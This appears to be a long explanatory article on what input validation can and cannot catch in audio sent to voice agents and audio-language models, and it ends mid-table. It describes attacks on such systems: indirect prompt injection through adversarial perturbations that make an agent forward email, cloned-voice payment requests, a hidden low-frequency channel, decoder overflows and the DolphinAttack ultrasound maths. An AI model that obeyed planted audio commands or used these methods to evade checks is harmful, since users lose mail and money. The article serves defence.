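# What input validation can and cannot catch in audio sent to AI systems

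## How audio reaches an AI system and what validating it means

Audio input validation is the practice of checking a recording or live stream of sound before a computer system acts on it. Such systems include voice assistants, speech recognisers (which turn speech into text) and audio-language models (language models that take audio directly as input). They all accept sound from people whose identity the operator usually cannot confirm. Most of the checks come from older work on web forms and file uploads. They can reliably establish that a file opens and that it holds, for example, twelve seconds of speech at a normal volume. It is harder to establish whether the voice belongs to the person it sounds like, or whether the speaker's request should be followed, and a recording can pass every routine check with both questions unanswered.

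### From air to samples to tokens

A microphone converts changes in air pressure into a varying voltage. A converter measures that voltage at regular intervals and stores each measurement as a number, called a sample. Speech systems commonly use 16,000 samples a second, each a 16-bit whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. Twelve seconds of single-channel sound at that rate take up 192,000 samples, or 384,000 bytes. The highest frequency the samples can represent is half the sampling rate, or 8,000 hertz, which is enough for intelligible speech. However, the hardware does not capture sound perfectly. *Attack and Defence Modelling for Attacks via the Speech Interface* (Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith, 2019) describes "silent" attacks, in which commands pitched above human hearing end up in the recorded signal because the microphone's response is not linear.

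The samples then go into a file. A WAV file usually stores them unchanged, after a header that gives the sampling rate, the number of channels, the bits per sample and the length of the data. MP3, AAC and Opus files are much smaller because the encoder discards detail that listeners are unlikely to miss and stores a compact description of the rest. A decoder rebuilds samples from that description, but they don't exactly match the originals, so re-encoding a recording changes its samples even if nobody can hear a difference.

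Most speech models work on features computed from the raw samples. To compute them, software usually cuts the sound into short overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart, and measures each frame's energy in several dozen frequency bands. With 80 bands, twelve seconds of sound produce about 1,200 frames and 96,000 numbers. A neural network turns these numbers into either text or another representation that a language model can use. A validation check can run at any stage, but it can examine only the data available at that stage: bytes before decoding, samples after decoding, and words once a recogniser has produced them.

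### The cascade and the direct model

In the voice assistants that Bispham and colleagues described, a recogniser turned acoustic features into a sequence of words, and a language-understanding component extracted the user's intent from them. A dialogue manager then chose an action, and other components carried it out or spoke a reply. The first two stages relied on machine learning. The dialogue manager followed hand-written rules, so the assistant could take only the actions those rules covered.

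Language models now handle the middle of this chain. In a cascade, a speech recogniser produces a transcript, and a language model works from the transcript alone. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* that this design loses acoustic information and adds delay. Newer systems therefore tend to use a single audio-language model. Some of these convert sound into discrete audio tokens, entries from a fixed list that the language model handles much as it handles pieces of words. Others project continuous acoustic features into the same numerical space as the text. Tokens are compact, while continuous features keep more acoustic detail. A few hybrid models combine the two.

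The choice of design affects what an operator can check. A cascade produces a transcript, which the operator can log, search and pass through any filter made for text. But a real voice and a good imitation of the same words will produce the same transcript. An audio-language model retains the tone of voice and background sounds, but the operator has no text to inspect at the point of entry.

Chen and colleagues also note that the purpose of audio can be ambiguous. When a user uploads a recording and types a request to summarise it, the recording is data. In a spoken conversation, the audio may contain the user's instruction, material for the model to analyse, or both. A person who says "summarise this" and then plays a clip combines an instruction and data in one audio stream, and nothing in the signal marks where one ends and the other starts. A misreading is more serious when the model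 can also use tools, as some commercial voice agents can, because it may lead to an action as well as a wrong answer.

### What validation means

A widely used catalogue of software weaknesses contains an entry on this subject, MITRE's *CWE-20*. The weakness it describes is that a product fails to check, or checks wrongly, that its input has the properties needed to process it safely and correctly. The corresponding page of a guide for developers, OWASP's *Validate All Inputs*, has a narrower definition: techniques that let only properly formatted data into a system. (OWASP is a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security.)

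Input validation is usually divided into syntactic and semantic validation. Syntactic validation checks that the input has the right form. In an example from OWASP's *C5* (2018), an account number must have exactly four digits. Semantic validation checks that the content is acceptable in its context, such as whether a start date falls before an end date. In MITRE's example, "boat" is a valid string of letters but the wrong input for a colour field.

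Both ideas apply to audio. A syntactic check on a voicemail tests whether the bytes follow the rules of the WAV format. A semantic check might require that the message last between one second and three minutes and contain speech. The word "semantic" can mislead, because here it has little to do with what the speaker means. A voicemail in which the caller asks for a wire transfer is semantically valid if the system expects voicemails.

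MITRE uses "validation" in the strict sense of checking input without changing it. Poll (2024), in *Secure Input Handling*, a set of lecture notes on software security, likewise separates validation, which rejects bad input, from sanitisation, which alters the input and lets it through. By that standard, filtering out high frequencies or re-encoding a clip to destroy any hidden content is sanitisation. A third operation, canonicalisation, converts equivalent inputs to one standard form, for instance by decoding every upload to 16,000 samples a second. Poll recommends doing this before validation, since a check may otherwise miss a bad input in an unusual format, but notes that the converting code then has to handle unchecked input.

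Poll also warns about cases where the code that validates an input interprets it differently from the code that later uses it. An operator creates this mismatch by putting a separate speech recogniser in front of an audio-language model to get a transcript to inspect. The inspector reads the recogniser's transcript, while the model processes the audio itself.

None of these sources presents validation as complete protection. MITRE gives the example of the surname O'Reilly, which any sensible check would accept but which can still break a database query, because the apostrophe has a special meaning in the query. MDN's *Input validation*, from Mozilla's reference site for web developers, gives the general reason, which is that a generic check is made without knowledge of the specific context in which the input will end up. MITRE and OWASP advise listing what is acceptable and refusing everything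 else, which works for account numbers but not for open-ended speech, because nobody can list everything acceptable that a speaker might say.

Bispham and colleagues discuss controlled natural language, a version of English or another language with its vocabulary and grammar restricted so that every sentence has a single machine-readable meaning. Designers have used it where misunderstanding is dangerous, such as in military robotics. For spoken input, the vocabulary must also contain no two words that sound alike. Even then, Bispham and colleagues doubt that it would stop an attacker who plays sounds from outside the vocabulary that the recogniser mistakes for words inside it. A restricted language also defeats the purpose of most voice products, which is to let people talk as they normally do.

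### Four questions and four recordings

For audio it helps to split validation into four separate questions.

- Is the file well formed? It has structural conformance if it obeys the rules of its format, so that a correct decoder can read it.
- Is the signal in range? Signal checks test measurable properties of the decoded sound, such as its duration, level and bandwidth, or the presence of speech.
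- Is the recording authentic? It is if it is what the sender presents it as: this speaker, on this occasion, unaltered since.
- Is it safe to act on? That depends on what the system would do next, for whom, and how easily someone could undo it.

In OWASP's terms, syntactic validation checks the file, and semantic validation, as most developers apply it, checks the signal. MITRE's list of properties to check also includes authenticity, with a cryptographic signature as the example, and conformance to business rules. Validation can therefore cover authenticity and safe action, although an ordinary upload check does not.

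An invented example illustrates the differences. An employee has a voice agent that processes voicemail and audio clips and can send email and pay invoices. This is close to existing practice, as Chen and colleagues mention self-hosted agents that automatically fetch media from web pages, messages and other applications. The agent receives four recordings, each twelve seconds long.

Recording A is a WAV file whose header lists ten times as many bytes of sound as the file contains. Recording B is a podcast clip that the employee wants the agent to summarise. An attacker has added an adversarial perturbation, a small change computed to make a model respond as the attacker wants while people hear little or nothing odd. This one is meant to make the agent forward the employee's email. Recording C is a clean voicemail, made by an attacker with voice-cloning software, in which the employee's manager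 seems to ask for payment of an invoice to a new bank account before the end of the day. In recording D, the real manager says the same words.

| Recording | Well formed? | Signal in range? | Authentic? | Safe to act on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: false header | No | Unknown until something decodes it | Unknown | No |
| B: perturbed podcast clip | Yes | Yes | No, altered after publication | No, if the agent follows the hidden instruction |
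| C: cloned manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| D: real manager | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the manager's authority and on the invoice |

The entry for D matters as much as the others, because a fully authentic recording can still lead to a bad payment if the manager has no authority to approve that sum or believed a forged invoice. A request can also be legitimate when software produced the voice, as when someone who has lost the ability to speak leaves a voicemail through a speech synthesiser.

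### Attacks on bugs and attacks on features

Poll's distinction between malicious inputs that exploit a bug and those that exploit a feature explains why A belongs apart from the rest. If a specially made image overflows a memory buffer in the library that displays it, the library has a bug, which its makers can fix. In SQL injection, by contrast, an attacker types database commands into a web form, the website pastes them into its own query, and the database runs them, as it is designed to do. The problem comes from how the website and the database work together, and Poll observes that it is no longer obvious which of them is to blame. *LangSec revisited* (Poll, 2018) had earlier drawn much the same contrast, between flaws in processing input and flaws in forwarding it to another system.

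Recording A is meant to exploit a bug. A decoder that doesn't check the length given in the header might read past the end of the data. Format checks are well suited to this kind of attack because a validator can compare the file with a written standard and reject it for any mismatch.

With recording C, every component works as designed. The decoder handles the file correctly, the recogniser gets every word right, and the agent correctly works out that the speaker wants an invoice paid. The agent then pays it, just as it would for recording D, even though the request in C comes from the wrong person. In Poll's scheme, this is closest to missing access control, which he lists among the faults that remain even when a program interprets all its input correctly.

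Recording B is harder to classify. It resembles injection in that material supplied as data ends up working as a command. Security researchers call it indirect prompt injection when a third party plants an instruction in something the user asked the model only to process. But no one intended the model to react to the perturbation this way, and Bispham and colleagues describe concealed voice commands as exploiting unintended functionality. Whichever label fits better, a format check will find nothing wrong with B, because the file is correctly formatted.

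The standard defences against injection are also hard to apply to speech. Poll notes that injection attacks typically rely on special characters or reserved words, such as the apostrophe in a database query. A programmer can neutralise these or send the command and data to the database separately. Spoken language has no reserved words that mark an utterance as a command, so there is nothing to neutralise. In *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, von Hippel and Miyazono nevertheless argue that securing AI tool use belongs to language-theoretic security, in which researchers treat every input as a sentence in some language and ask which program interprets it. This framing is useful for B, but it leaves open how to separate instructions from data within one stream of sound.

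### How to read a detector's results

A file either conforms to its format or does not, but most authenticity tests produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a recording counts as suspicious. Suppose a laboratory tries a cloned-voice detector on 100 cloned voicemails and 1,000 real ones, at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Cloned messages flagged (of 100) | Real messages flagged (of 1,000) | True positive rate | False positive rate |
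|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80 | 20 | 80% | 2% |
| Middle | 95 | 50 | 95% | 5% |
| Loose | 99 | 200 | 99% | 20% |

The true positive rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless recordings that it flags by mistake. Adjusting the threshold to catch more attacks generally also flags more harmless recordings. At the middle setting, the detector misses 5 per cent of the clones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the real messages. Because these two error rates are equal, 5 per cent is the detector's equal error rate. This figure is useful for comparing detectors, but an operator may have good reason to use a different threshold.

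The area under the curve summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. Using straight lines to connect the three points above and the two endpoints, where the detector flags nothing and everything, gives an area of about 0.98. This means a randomly chosen cloned message will get a higher score than a randomly chosen real one about 98% of the time.

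All these numbers depend on the attacks used in the test. Bispham and colleagues cite a classifier that caught 99.8 per cent of one kind of disguised voice command, but they report that its designers expected attackers to respond with better disguises. An adaptive attacker, who knows the check and designs the recording to pass it, can push the true positive rate far below the published value.

The numbers also don't reflect how rare attacks are. If a company using the middle threshold receives 10,000 real voicemails and 10 cloned ones, the detector flags nine or ten of the clones and about 500 real messages. Fewer than one in fifty flagged messages is therefore an attack.

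## What file checks catch: containers, headers and decoders

Of the four recordings, only A has a faulty file. The employee's voice agent can find the fault with a few quick comparisons before it decodes any sound. A validator normally checks an upload's name and declared type, then its first bytes, its size, each header field, and whether those fields agree with one another, before finally trying to decode the file.

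### Name, first bytes and size

The sender of an uploaded file controls both its extension, such as .wav, and its MIME type, such as audio/wav, which the sending program declares alongside the file. MDN advises sites to accept only the types they need, based on the extension. This check doesn't verify what the file contains. MDN also advises sites to treat the file name as untrusted input and, if possible, replace it with a name they generate.

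Magic bytes are a fixed sequence at a known position that identifies a format. In a WAV file, the first four bytes spell "RIFF", the name of a general container format, and another four, starting at byte 8, spell "WAVE". In an example from Digital Preservation Finland's *File does not start with RIFF header*, JHOVE, a validator that archives use, reported an error at the first byte and classed the file as not well formed. Comparing the magic bytes with the two labels exposes a program renamed as a recording. WhatsApp checks the files its users exchange for this kind of disguise, according to Meta (2026). But anyone can put the right eight bytes in the right places, and recording A has them.

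A size limit protects the server only if the server applies it early enough. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on a server, by default accepts up to 25 megabytes of audio for transcription. OSV's *GHSA-v82g-2437-67m2* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, reports that some versions read the whole upload into memory before checking its size. An attacker could therefore use up the server's memory with a file that exceeds the limit. The suggested fix is to read at most one byte more than the limit, which is enough to tell that a file is too large. Recording A is under 0.4 megabytes, so it passes the size check.

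### The header of recording A

After the magic bytes, a WAV file is a series of chunks, each with a four-character name, a length and contents. The "fmt " chunk describes the sound, and the "data" chunk holds the samples. Kabal's *File Description* gives the formulas that connect the fields.

The twelve seconds of sound take up 384,000 bytes and the simplest header for uncompressed sound adds 44, so the file should be 384,044 bytes long. The RIFF size field holds the number of bytes that come after it, which is the length of the file minus 8, or 384,036. PJRC's *WAVE PCM soundfile format* gives the field's value as 36 plus the size of the data, which is the same number.

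| Field | Correct value | What the validator compares it with | A false value this exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIFF size | 384,036 | File length minus 8 | 3,840,036 |
| Channels | 1 | A list of permitted values | 0 |
| Sampling rate | 16,000 | A list of permitted values | 7 |
| Block align (bytes per sample, all channels) | 2 | Channels × bits per sample ÷ 8 | 4 |
| Byte rate | 32,000 | Sampling rate × block align | 16,000 |
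| Bits per sample | 16 | A list of permitted values | 0 |
| Data size | 384,000 | Bytes left in the file after the header | 3,840,000 |

Recording A has the last of these faults. Its header gives a data size of 3,840,000 bytes, or two minutes of sound. Many voicemails last that long, so a check on single fields accepts the number. But no RIFF size is consistent with both the data size and the length of the file. If the attacker leaves the RIFF size at 384,036, it matches the file's length, but the declared data chunk is ten times larger than the container around it. If the attacker raises it to 3,840,036, it matches the data size, but both fields exceed the number of bytes that arrived.

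*BWF MetaEdit Help*, a guide for archivists from the US government's Federal Agencies Digitization Guidelines Initiative, lists this fault as "truncated" and suggests an interrupted transfer as a possible cause. An upload cut off by a dropped connection would produce the same mismatch as recording A. Refusing the file is still right, but the mismatch is poor evidence of an attack.

Some false headers contain no contradiction. If the attacker changes the sampling rate to 48,000 and the byte rate to 96,000, every formula in the table still holds, and 48,000 is an ordinary rate. The decoder will play the twelve seconds of speech in four seconds, and nothing in the file shows that this is wrong.

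A validator can also be too strict. Kabal warns that some programs assume the header is always 44 bytes long, when a legitimate file may contain further chunks, such as the one broadcasters use for production details. The validator has to use each chunk's length to find the next chunk, and stop if a length points past the end of the file.

### Trial decoding

The last check is to run a decoder over the whole file and see whether it reports an error. How much this catches depends on the format. Bitsgalore's *Breaking WAVEs (and some FLACs too)* (2017) describes a small test for a library that was copying its audio CDs. The tester damaged a WAV file in three ways, removing one byte from the end, 2,032 bytes from the end, or one byte from the middle, and ran four tools on the damaged files.

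JHOVE passed all three damaged files as valid. FFmpeg, a popular conversion program, reported an error for each file missing a single byte but not for the one missing 2,032 bytes. Its error messages suggest that it was reading sound in four-byte blocks, and because 2,032 is a multiple of four, the shortened file still ended on a complete block. shntool, which looks specifically for truncation, caught all three. With FLAC, a compressed format, FFmpeg and the format's own tool caught every damaged file, but shntool caught none.

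These were the 2016 versions of the tools, and the developers of the fourth, MediaInfo, responded by adding a truncation check for WAV. The difference between the formats will probably persist in newer versions, because damage disrupts the internal structure of compressed data, while uncompressed samples are a series of numbers with no such structure. Recording A is also missing a whole number of blocks, so a decoder that behaved like the 2016 version of FFmpeg would accept it as a normal twelve-second message.

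JHOVE's documentation may explain its failure. In *Class WaveModule*, McGath writes that WAV has no published specification and that he built the validator from several Internet sources. Kabal, however, traces the format to Microsoft documents. Given this disagreement over whether a specification exists, a status of "valid" calls for some caution.

### Small files that fill the memory

Compression makes a limit on file size much less useful. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3404* (2026) gives an example from vLLM. At a very low bit rate, a 25-megabyte Opus file can hold about 8.7 hours of sound. Decoding it produced about 5.7 gigabytes of samples, which vLLM then copied into a second block of memory, bringing peak memory use to about 14.9 gigabytes for one request. vLLM also limited clips to 30 seconds, but applied that limit only after decoding the whole file.

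The file in this attack is a valid Opus file within the size limit, but a few such requests at the same time could stop the server. To prevent this, the decoder has to count samples as it produces them and stop when it reaches the maximum. For an agent that takes messages of up to three minutes at 16,000 samples a second, the maximum is 2,880,000 samples.

### One file, two readings

Some files are valid in two formats at once. A program that opens ZIP archives looks for an index near the end of the file, while a WAV reader starts at the beginning, so an attacker can append an archive to a working recording and both programs will open the file. A site that accepts only audio may then store and distribute the archive. Comparing the RIFF size with the file length catches a simple append, because the file is longer than its header indicates. However, an attacker can avoid this mismatch by wrapping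 the archive in an extra chunk and correcting the RIFF size. WAV readers normally skip chunks they don't recognise, so a validator has to reject or remove unknown chunks to keep the archive out.

Even within one format, the code that checks a file and the code that uses it can interpret it differently, which security researchers call a parser differential. Poll gives a web example in which the two extracted different host names from the same address. A similar problem could occur with WAV files. Kabal points out that one field gives the "number of samples" without making clear whether a stereo recording counts each channel separately, so two programs could calculate lengths that differ by a factor of two.

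Most speech models require a single channel of audio, so files with several channels must first be mixed into one. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-34760* (2026), vLLM did this with Librosa, a software library that takes a plain average of all the channels. The international standard for this step, ITU-R BS.775-4, prescribes a weighted mix, and many consumer devices leave out the low-frequency channel, which is meant for a subwoofer. An attacker can therefore put ordinary speech in the front channels and something else in the low-frequency channel. People who play the file on these devices hear only the speech, while the model receives both.

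The effect is large. Suppose that at one instant the two front channels each have the value 3,000, the low-frequency channel has 6,000 and the other three are silent. The plain average of the six channels is 2,000, and half of that comes from the low-frequency channel, which the listener never hears. GitLab lists voice authentication, content moderation and transcription as possible targets, but gives no example of a real attack. vLLM's developers corrected the mixing in version 0.18.0.

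Changing the sampling rate can cause the same kind of disagreement. A program converting audio from 48,000 samples a second to 16,000 should first filter out everything above 8,000 hertz. If it just keeps every third sample, a faint tone at 15,000 hertz becomes a clearly audible one at 1,000. If the validator filters first and the model's own loading code doesn't, the model gets a sound that was absent from the version the validator examined.

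### A flaw that the specification left open

In languages such as C and C++, code that uses a false length without checking it may write data past the end of the memory it has reserved. An attacker who controls that data can sometimes take over the program.

A recent example involves an AI feature in Google Messages, a texting app for Android phones. The app transcribes incoming audio automatically, so the phone has to decode a recording before its owner opens the message. Project Zero (2026), a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities, found that the phone used every decoder it had for this job, including Dolby's Unified Decoder, which handles formats made for films and television. People rarely send these formats in messages, and Android phones don't come with software to create them.

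The flaw, CVE-2025-54957, lay in how the decoder handled blocks of metadata in the Dolby Digital Plus format. Each block has a length field that can encode numbers of practically any size, and Project Zero points out that the public specification sets no upper limit. The decoder rounded the length up to a multiple of eight and reserved that much memory. But it stored the rounded length in a fixed number of bits, and a result too large for those bits wraps around to zero.

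An integer overflow is easier to see with small numbers. Eight bits can hold values up to 255, so when a decoder rounds a length of 250 up to 256, the result wraps to 0 and the decoder reserves no memory. It then copies the block using the original 250 as its limit and overwrites adjacent memory. The Dolby decoder had this bug with 64-bit lengths close to the maximum, and the researchers used it to run their own code on a Pixel 9 without any action by the phone's owner.

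A file can conform to its format and still be unsafe to decode. In its security notice, Dolby describes the trigger as a "manually edited (though 'valid')" stream that its own authoring tools cannot produce. The specification set no limits on the field involved, so a validator that only applied the written limits would have accepted the stream. Comparing the size of the metadata block with that of its container would have exposed the problem. The container's length field has 16 bits and so cannot exceed 65,535, which means a block near the 64-bit maximum cannot fit inside. The same comparison exposes recording A, but when the specification doesn't require this check, a developer has to think of adding it.

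Dolby and Project Zero disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Dolby rated it medium and wrote that on devices other than Android phones it would usually crash or restart the media player. Project Zero replied that even the worst memory flaws usually cause crashes, and that an attacker could run code inside the decoder without a second bug. Project Zero has the stronger argument because it had a working attack. Pixel phones did not get a fix until 5 January 2026, 82 days after the flaw became public. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Dolby Decoder Can Allow Zero-Click Attacks* reports that Microsoft had fixed the flaw in October on Windows, where an attack required some action by the user.

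### Safer decoding and what it costs

The easiest remedy is to support fewer formats. Project Zero recommends taking the Dolby decoder and other rarely used ones out of the automatic path. For a voice agent that receives voicemail, WAV and two or three common compressed formats would probably be enough. The operator has to switch off the unwanted decoders rather than just filter by file extension, because many decoding programs choose a decoder from the file's contents. Some legitimate senders will then get an error message, and accepting only WAV would shut out most voice messages recorded on phones.

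Another option is to write the code that reads files in a memory-safe language, which prevents a program from writing outside the memory it has reserved. WhatsApp has done this for the code that checks media files. After researchers found a serious flaw in Android's media software in 2015, WhatsApp could not fix the flaw on users' phones, so it adapted its own code to detect video files that broke the rules of the MP4 format. Attackers could target that code too, because it was written in C++ and ran automatically on files from strangers. Meta's engineers replaced 160,000 lines of C++ with 90,000 lines of Rust, a memory-safe language. They wrote the new version alongside the old one and tested the two against each other with generated files. Meta reports that the Rust version ran faster and used less memory, but made the app larger at first and required new build tools for every platform.

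A full rewrite isn't always necessary. Apple's devices contain the same Dolby decoder, but it was compiled with an option that adds bounds checks, and Project Zero has so far been unable to exploit the flaw on a Mac or an iPhone. Memory safety also has limits, since the vLLM code that could fill 14.9 gigabytes was written in Python, a memory-safe language.

The language-theoretic approach (LangSec) also covers the design of the parser, the code that takes a file apart. Poll describes three steps. Developers first write a precise and preferably formal description of valid input. They then separate the code that recognises valid input from the code that uses it, so that nothing acts on half-checked data. Finally, they generate the parser from the description instead of writing it by hand. Byrd, in *Microsoft WAVE audio file*, provides such a description of WAV for a tool called Kaitai Struct,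 and warns that it probably contains bugs. Audio is awkward for this approach because WAV relies heavily on length fields, which the simple grammars that LangSec favours cannot express. Poll notes that length fields are also a well-known source of overflows.

Poll is also sceptical about putting a validator in front of a weak parser. Every parser already has to reject what it cannot read, so he considers the extra layer circular and would reserve it for old systems that nobody can update. WhatsApp was in roughly that position in 2015, and according to Meta, the extra layer protected users sooner than waiting for them to update their phones.

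Sandboxing limits the damage from a decoder, on the assumption that it will eventually fail. The operator runs the decoder as a separate process with capped memory and time and no access to the network, the employee's email or the payment system. Poll cites a rule from the developers of the Chromium browser that code should never combine more than two of three things: untrusted input, an unsafe language and high privileges. A decoder written in C++ already has the first two. Sandboxing adds some delay and engineering work, and it requires regular testing to make sure that the restrictions are in place. The Pixel 9 lacked a restriction on the decoder's system calls that the researchers found on several other Android devices. Project Zero estimates that this restriction would have added at least a month to building the attack.

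Re-encoding to PCM, the plain uncompressed samples of a basic WAV file, complements the sandbox. The sandboxed decoder converts each upload to single-channel sound at 16,000 samples a second, and a small program outside it writes a new header and discards the original file. This removes the false length in A, a hidden archive and any unknown chunks. If the validator and the model both work from the new samples, they also use the same channels and sampling rate. But a decoder still has to process the hostile file once, and the operator has to choose the right way to mix the channels. The conversion also loses any signed metadata that could help show where the recording came from.

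### Recordings B, C and D

Suppose the other three recordings arrive as single-channel, 16-bit WAV files at 16,000 samples a second. Each has an acceptable name and type, the right magic bytes and a length of 384,044 bytes. The RIFF size is 384,036, the byte rate 32,000, the block align 2 and the data size 384,000, so every comparison in the table succeeds. The three files have identical 44-byte headers, so the podcast clip with the hidden perturbation, the clone of the manager's voice and the recording of the real manager differ only in their samples.

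Trial decoding does not separate them either. Every 16-bit pattern is a legal sample value, so any 384,000 bytes will decode into twelve seconds of sound.

The files already have the target format, so re-encoding copies their samples unchanged. The perturbation in B therefore reaches the model, and the agent receives the same request for payment in C as in D. If B had come as an MP3, the sandboxed decoder would have produced much the same samples as the agent's own decoder.

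## What signal checks catch: duration, level, bandwidth and speech presence

After decoding recordings B, C and D, the agent has 192,000 numbers for each and can run the signal checks. These checks mostly catch poor recordings, such as a call from a muted phone or a file too long to be a voicemail, before the agent spends money on transcribing them.

### Duration, level and distortion

Duration is the number of samples divided by the sampling rate. A lower limit rejects recordings that someone started by accident, and an upper limit controls the cost of processing. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Sirens' Whisper* that voice interfaces typically accept less than a minute of audio. They wrote shorter prompts so that their attack on language models that take speech would fit within that limit.

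Measuring loudness takes an extra step, because samples swing above and below zero and their plain average stays near zero however loud the sound is. The usual measure is the root mean square, or RMS:

RMS = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_N²) ÷ N)

For the four samples 1,000, −2,000, 2,000 and −1,000, the average is 0 but the RMS is about 1,581. Engineers usually convert the result to decibels relative to full scale, the largest value a sample can hold:

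level = 20 × log₁₀(RMS ÷ 32,768)

An RMS of 1,638 is one twentieth of full scale, or −26 decibels. Every 20 decibels is a factor of ten in amplitude, and every 6 decibels is roughly a factor of two. A very low level suggests a covered or distant microphone.

Clipping occurs when the incoming sound exceeds the converter's range, and the converter stores its highest or lowest value until the sound drops back. This flattens the peaks of the waves and adds harsh distortion. In 16-bit audio, the check counts samples at −32,768 or 32,767, and often only runs of several in a row, since an undistorted peak may just touch the limit. The check misses clipping if someone lowers the recording's volume afterwards, because the flattened peaks are then below the limit.

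DC offset is the average of all the samples. If the average is 500, the whole waveform is shifted upwards, usually because of a fault in the recording hardware. This inflates the RMS and leaves less room before clipping. The agent can subtract the average, although under MITRE's strict definition that is sanitisation rather than validation.

### Noise, bandwidth and quality scores

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the speech with everything else in the recording:

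SNR = 20 × log₁₀(RMS of speech ÷ RMS of noise)

A recording mixes speech and noise, so software commonly estimates the noise from the pauses. If the RMS is 1,638 while someone is talking and 164 during the pauses, the ratio is 10 and the SNR is 20 decibels. The RMS during speech also includes some noise, but at this ratio correcting for it changes the result very little. The estimate works for a steady hum, but it mostly misses a door slamming in the middle of a word, and it is unreliable when the speaker hardly pauses.

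To measure bandwidth, software uses a Fourier transform to split the sound into frequencies and finds the highest one that is clearly louder than the background. In a file with 16,000 samples a second, that frequency cannot exceed the Nyquist limit of 8,000 hertz. If there is nothing above 4,000 hertz, the sound probably passed through an older telephone system that took 8,000 samples a second. A speech recogniser trained on recordings with a wider frequency range may make more mistakes with it.

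Frequency measurements can also help when a header gives 48,000 samples a second for speech recorded at 16,000, a fault that the file checks missed. Every frequency triples on playback, so a man's voice with a pitch of 120 hertz comes out at 360. A limit on pitch would catch this, but it would also reject recordings of many small children, whose voices are that high.

Learned quality scores combine several kinds of damage in one number. Researchers ask listeners to rate recordings from 1 to 5, then train a neural network to predict the average rating from the sound alone. If the score is low, an operator can ask the caller to repeat the message, since the recogniser would probably transcribe it wrongly. The score measures how pleasant or clear the recording sounds, so a good synthetic voice with no background noise should score well.

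### Detecting speech

A voice activity detector estimates which parts of a recording contain speech. *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (2026), a study of removing conversation from recordings made in assisted-living homes, used three detectors to test whether any speech remained. Silero is a neural network that processes 512 samples, or 32 milliseconds, at a time, and the study set its threshold at 0.5. WebRTC's detector applies a statistical model to 30-millisecond frames. SpeechBrain's detector is also a neural network and gives a probability every 10 milliseconds. A 12-second recording contains 375 Silero windows, and an operator might require speech in at least 30 per cent of them.

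The study scored each detector on how well it detected speech, rather than attacks. The true positive rate is the share of speech frames it detected, and the false positive rate is the share of other frames it mistook for speech. With a lower threshold, a detector catches more quiet speech but also mistakes more coughs and traffic noise for speech.

Skipping silence saves computation and, more importantly, can keep invented speech out of transcripts. According to *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025), the widely used recogniser Whisper tends to invent speech in stretches where nobody is talking. An agent that acts on transcripts could mistake an invented sentence for an instruction. Some researchers now run a classifier first to find out who is speaking when, and transcribe only the parts with speech.

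### Speakers whom strict thresholds exclude

Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker*, worked with a Czech teenager who has a permanent opening in the windpipe and severe dysarthria, a loss of control over the speech muscles. PyAnnote, a general-purpose speech detector, could not reliably tell the teenager's weak voice from other sounds, so the researchers trained a small replacement on 1,057 one-second clips of the teenager's recordings, about half of them silence. The replacement uses simple measurements, including how noise-like the spectrum is and how often the waveform crosses zero. It counts a score of 0.3 as speech and tolerates pauses of up to two seconds within an utterance.

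The speech that PyAnnote handled so badly was still partly intelligible. On 25 short recordings, a recogniser trained for this speaker had a character error rate of 0.565, compared with an average of 0.708 for four of the speaker's own assistants. An agent with a standard speech check might have rejected the recordings before they reached a recogniser.

Voice assistants also have to decide when someone has finished talking, and they often cut off people who stutter. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023) starts from a threshold meant to truncate no more than 3 per cent of requests from the general population. The researchers suspected that most of these cut-offs came from blocks, when a speaker is stuck and may produce only an inaudible gasp. They calculated higher thresholds from the speech of people with mild, moderate and severe stutters. The threshold for moderate stutters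 brought truncations below the 3 per cent target, but the assistant took longer to reply.

Software also labels children's voices poorly. *Challenges in Automated Processing of Speech from Child Wearables* (2025) compared voice-labelling software with a second human annotator on recordings from child-worn microphones. The software did best on women's voices, coming within 2 per cent of the annotator. The gap was still very large for other children near the wearer, perhaps because they were often far from the microphone and rare in the training data.

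Looser thresholds add some computation and delay for an operator but weaken security only slightly, because an attacker can usually supply a loud, clear recording.

### Commands sent by ultrasound

Searching a recording for ultrasound may not catch a "silent" command, which is pitched above human hearing. Speech Technology's *When Dolphins Attack* quotes a data scientist who recommends a classifier for signs of a voice above 20,000 hertz. Because of the frequencies involved in the attack, the recording may contain nothing for such a classifier to detect.

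An ideal microphone produces an output proportional to its input. A real one adds a small term proportional to the square of the input:

output = a·s(t) + b·s(t)²

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, used this flaw to send commands to Siri, Alexa and other assistants. Their signal was a steady ultrasonic tone, the carrier, whose strength followed the spoken command m(t):

s(t) = [1 + m(t)] × cos(2πft)

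Here f is the frequency of the carrier. Since cos²x equals ½ + ½cos 2x, squaring the signal gives two parts:

s(t)² = ½[1 + m(t)]² + ½[1 + m(t)]² × cos(4πft)

The second part lies around twice the carrier frequency. The microphone's low-pass filter, which blocks high frequencies, removes it together with the original signal around f. The recording then contains only the first part, multiplied by b:

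b/2 + b·m(t) + (b/2)·m(t)²

The middle term is the command, now at normal speech frequencies. The last term is a residue that ordinary speech wouldn't leave.

Suppose the carrier is at 25,000 hertz and the "command" is a single tone, m(t) = 0.5 × cos(2π × 400t).

| Frequency (hertz) | Source | In the recording? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Squared term | Usually not, as most recording circuits block a constant voltage |
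| 400 | Squared term: the command, amplitude 0.5b | Yes |
| 800 | Squared term: the residue, amplitude 0.0625b | Yes |
| 24,600 to 25,400 | Linear term: the signal as played | No, the filter removes it |
| 49,200 to 50,800 | Squared term | No, the filter removes it |

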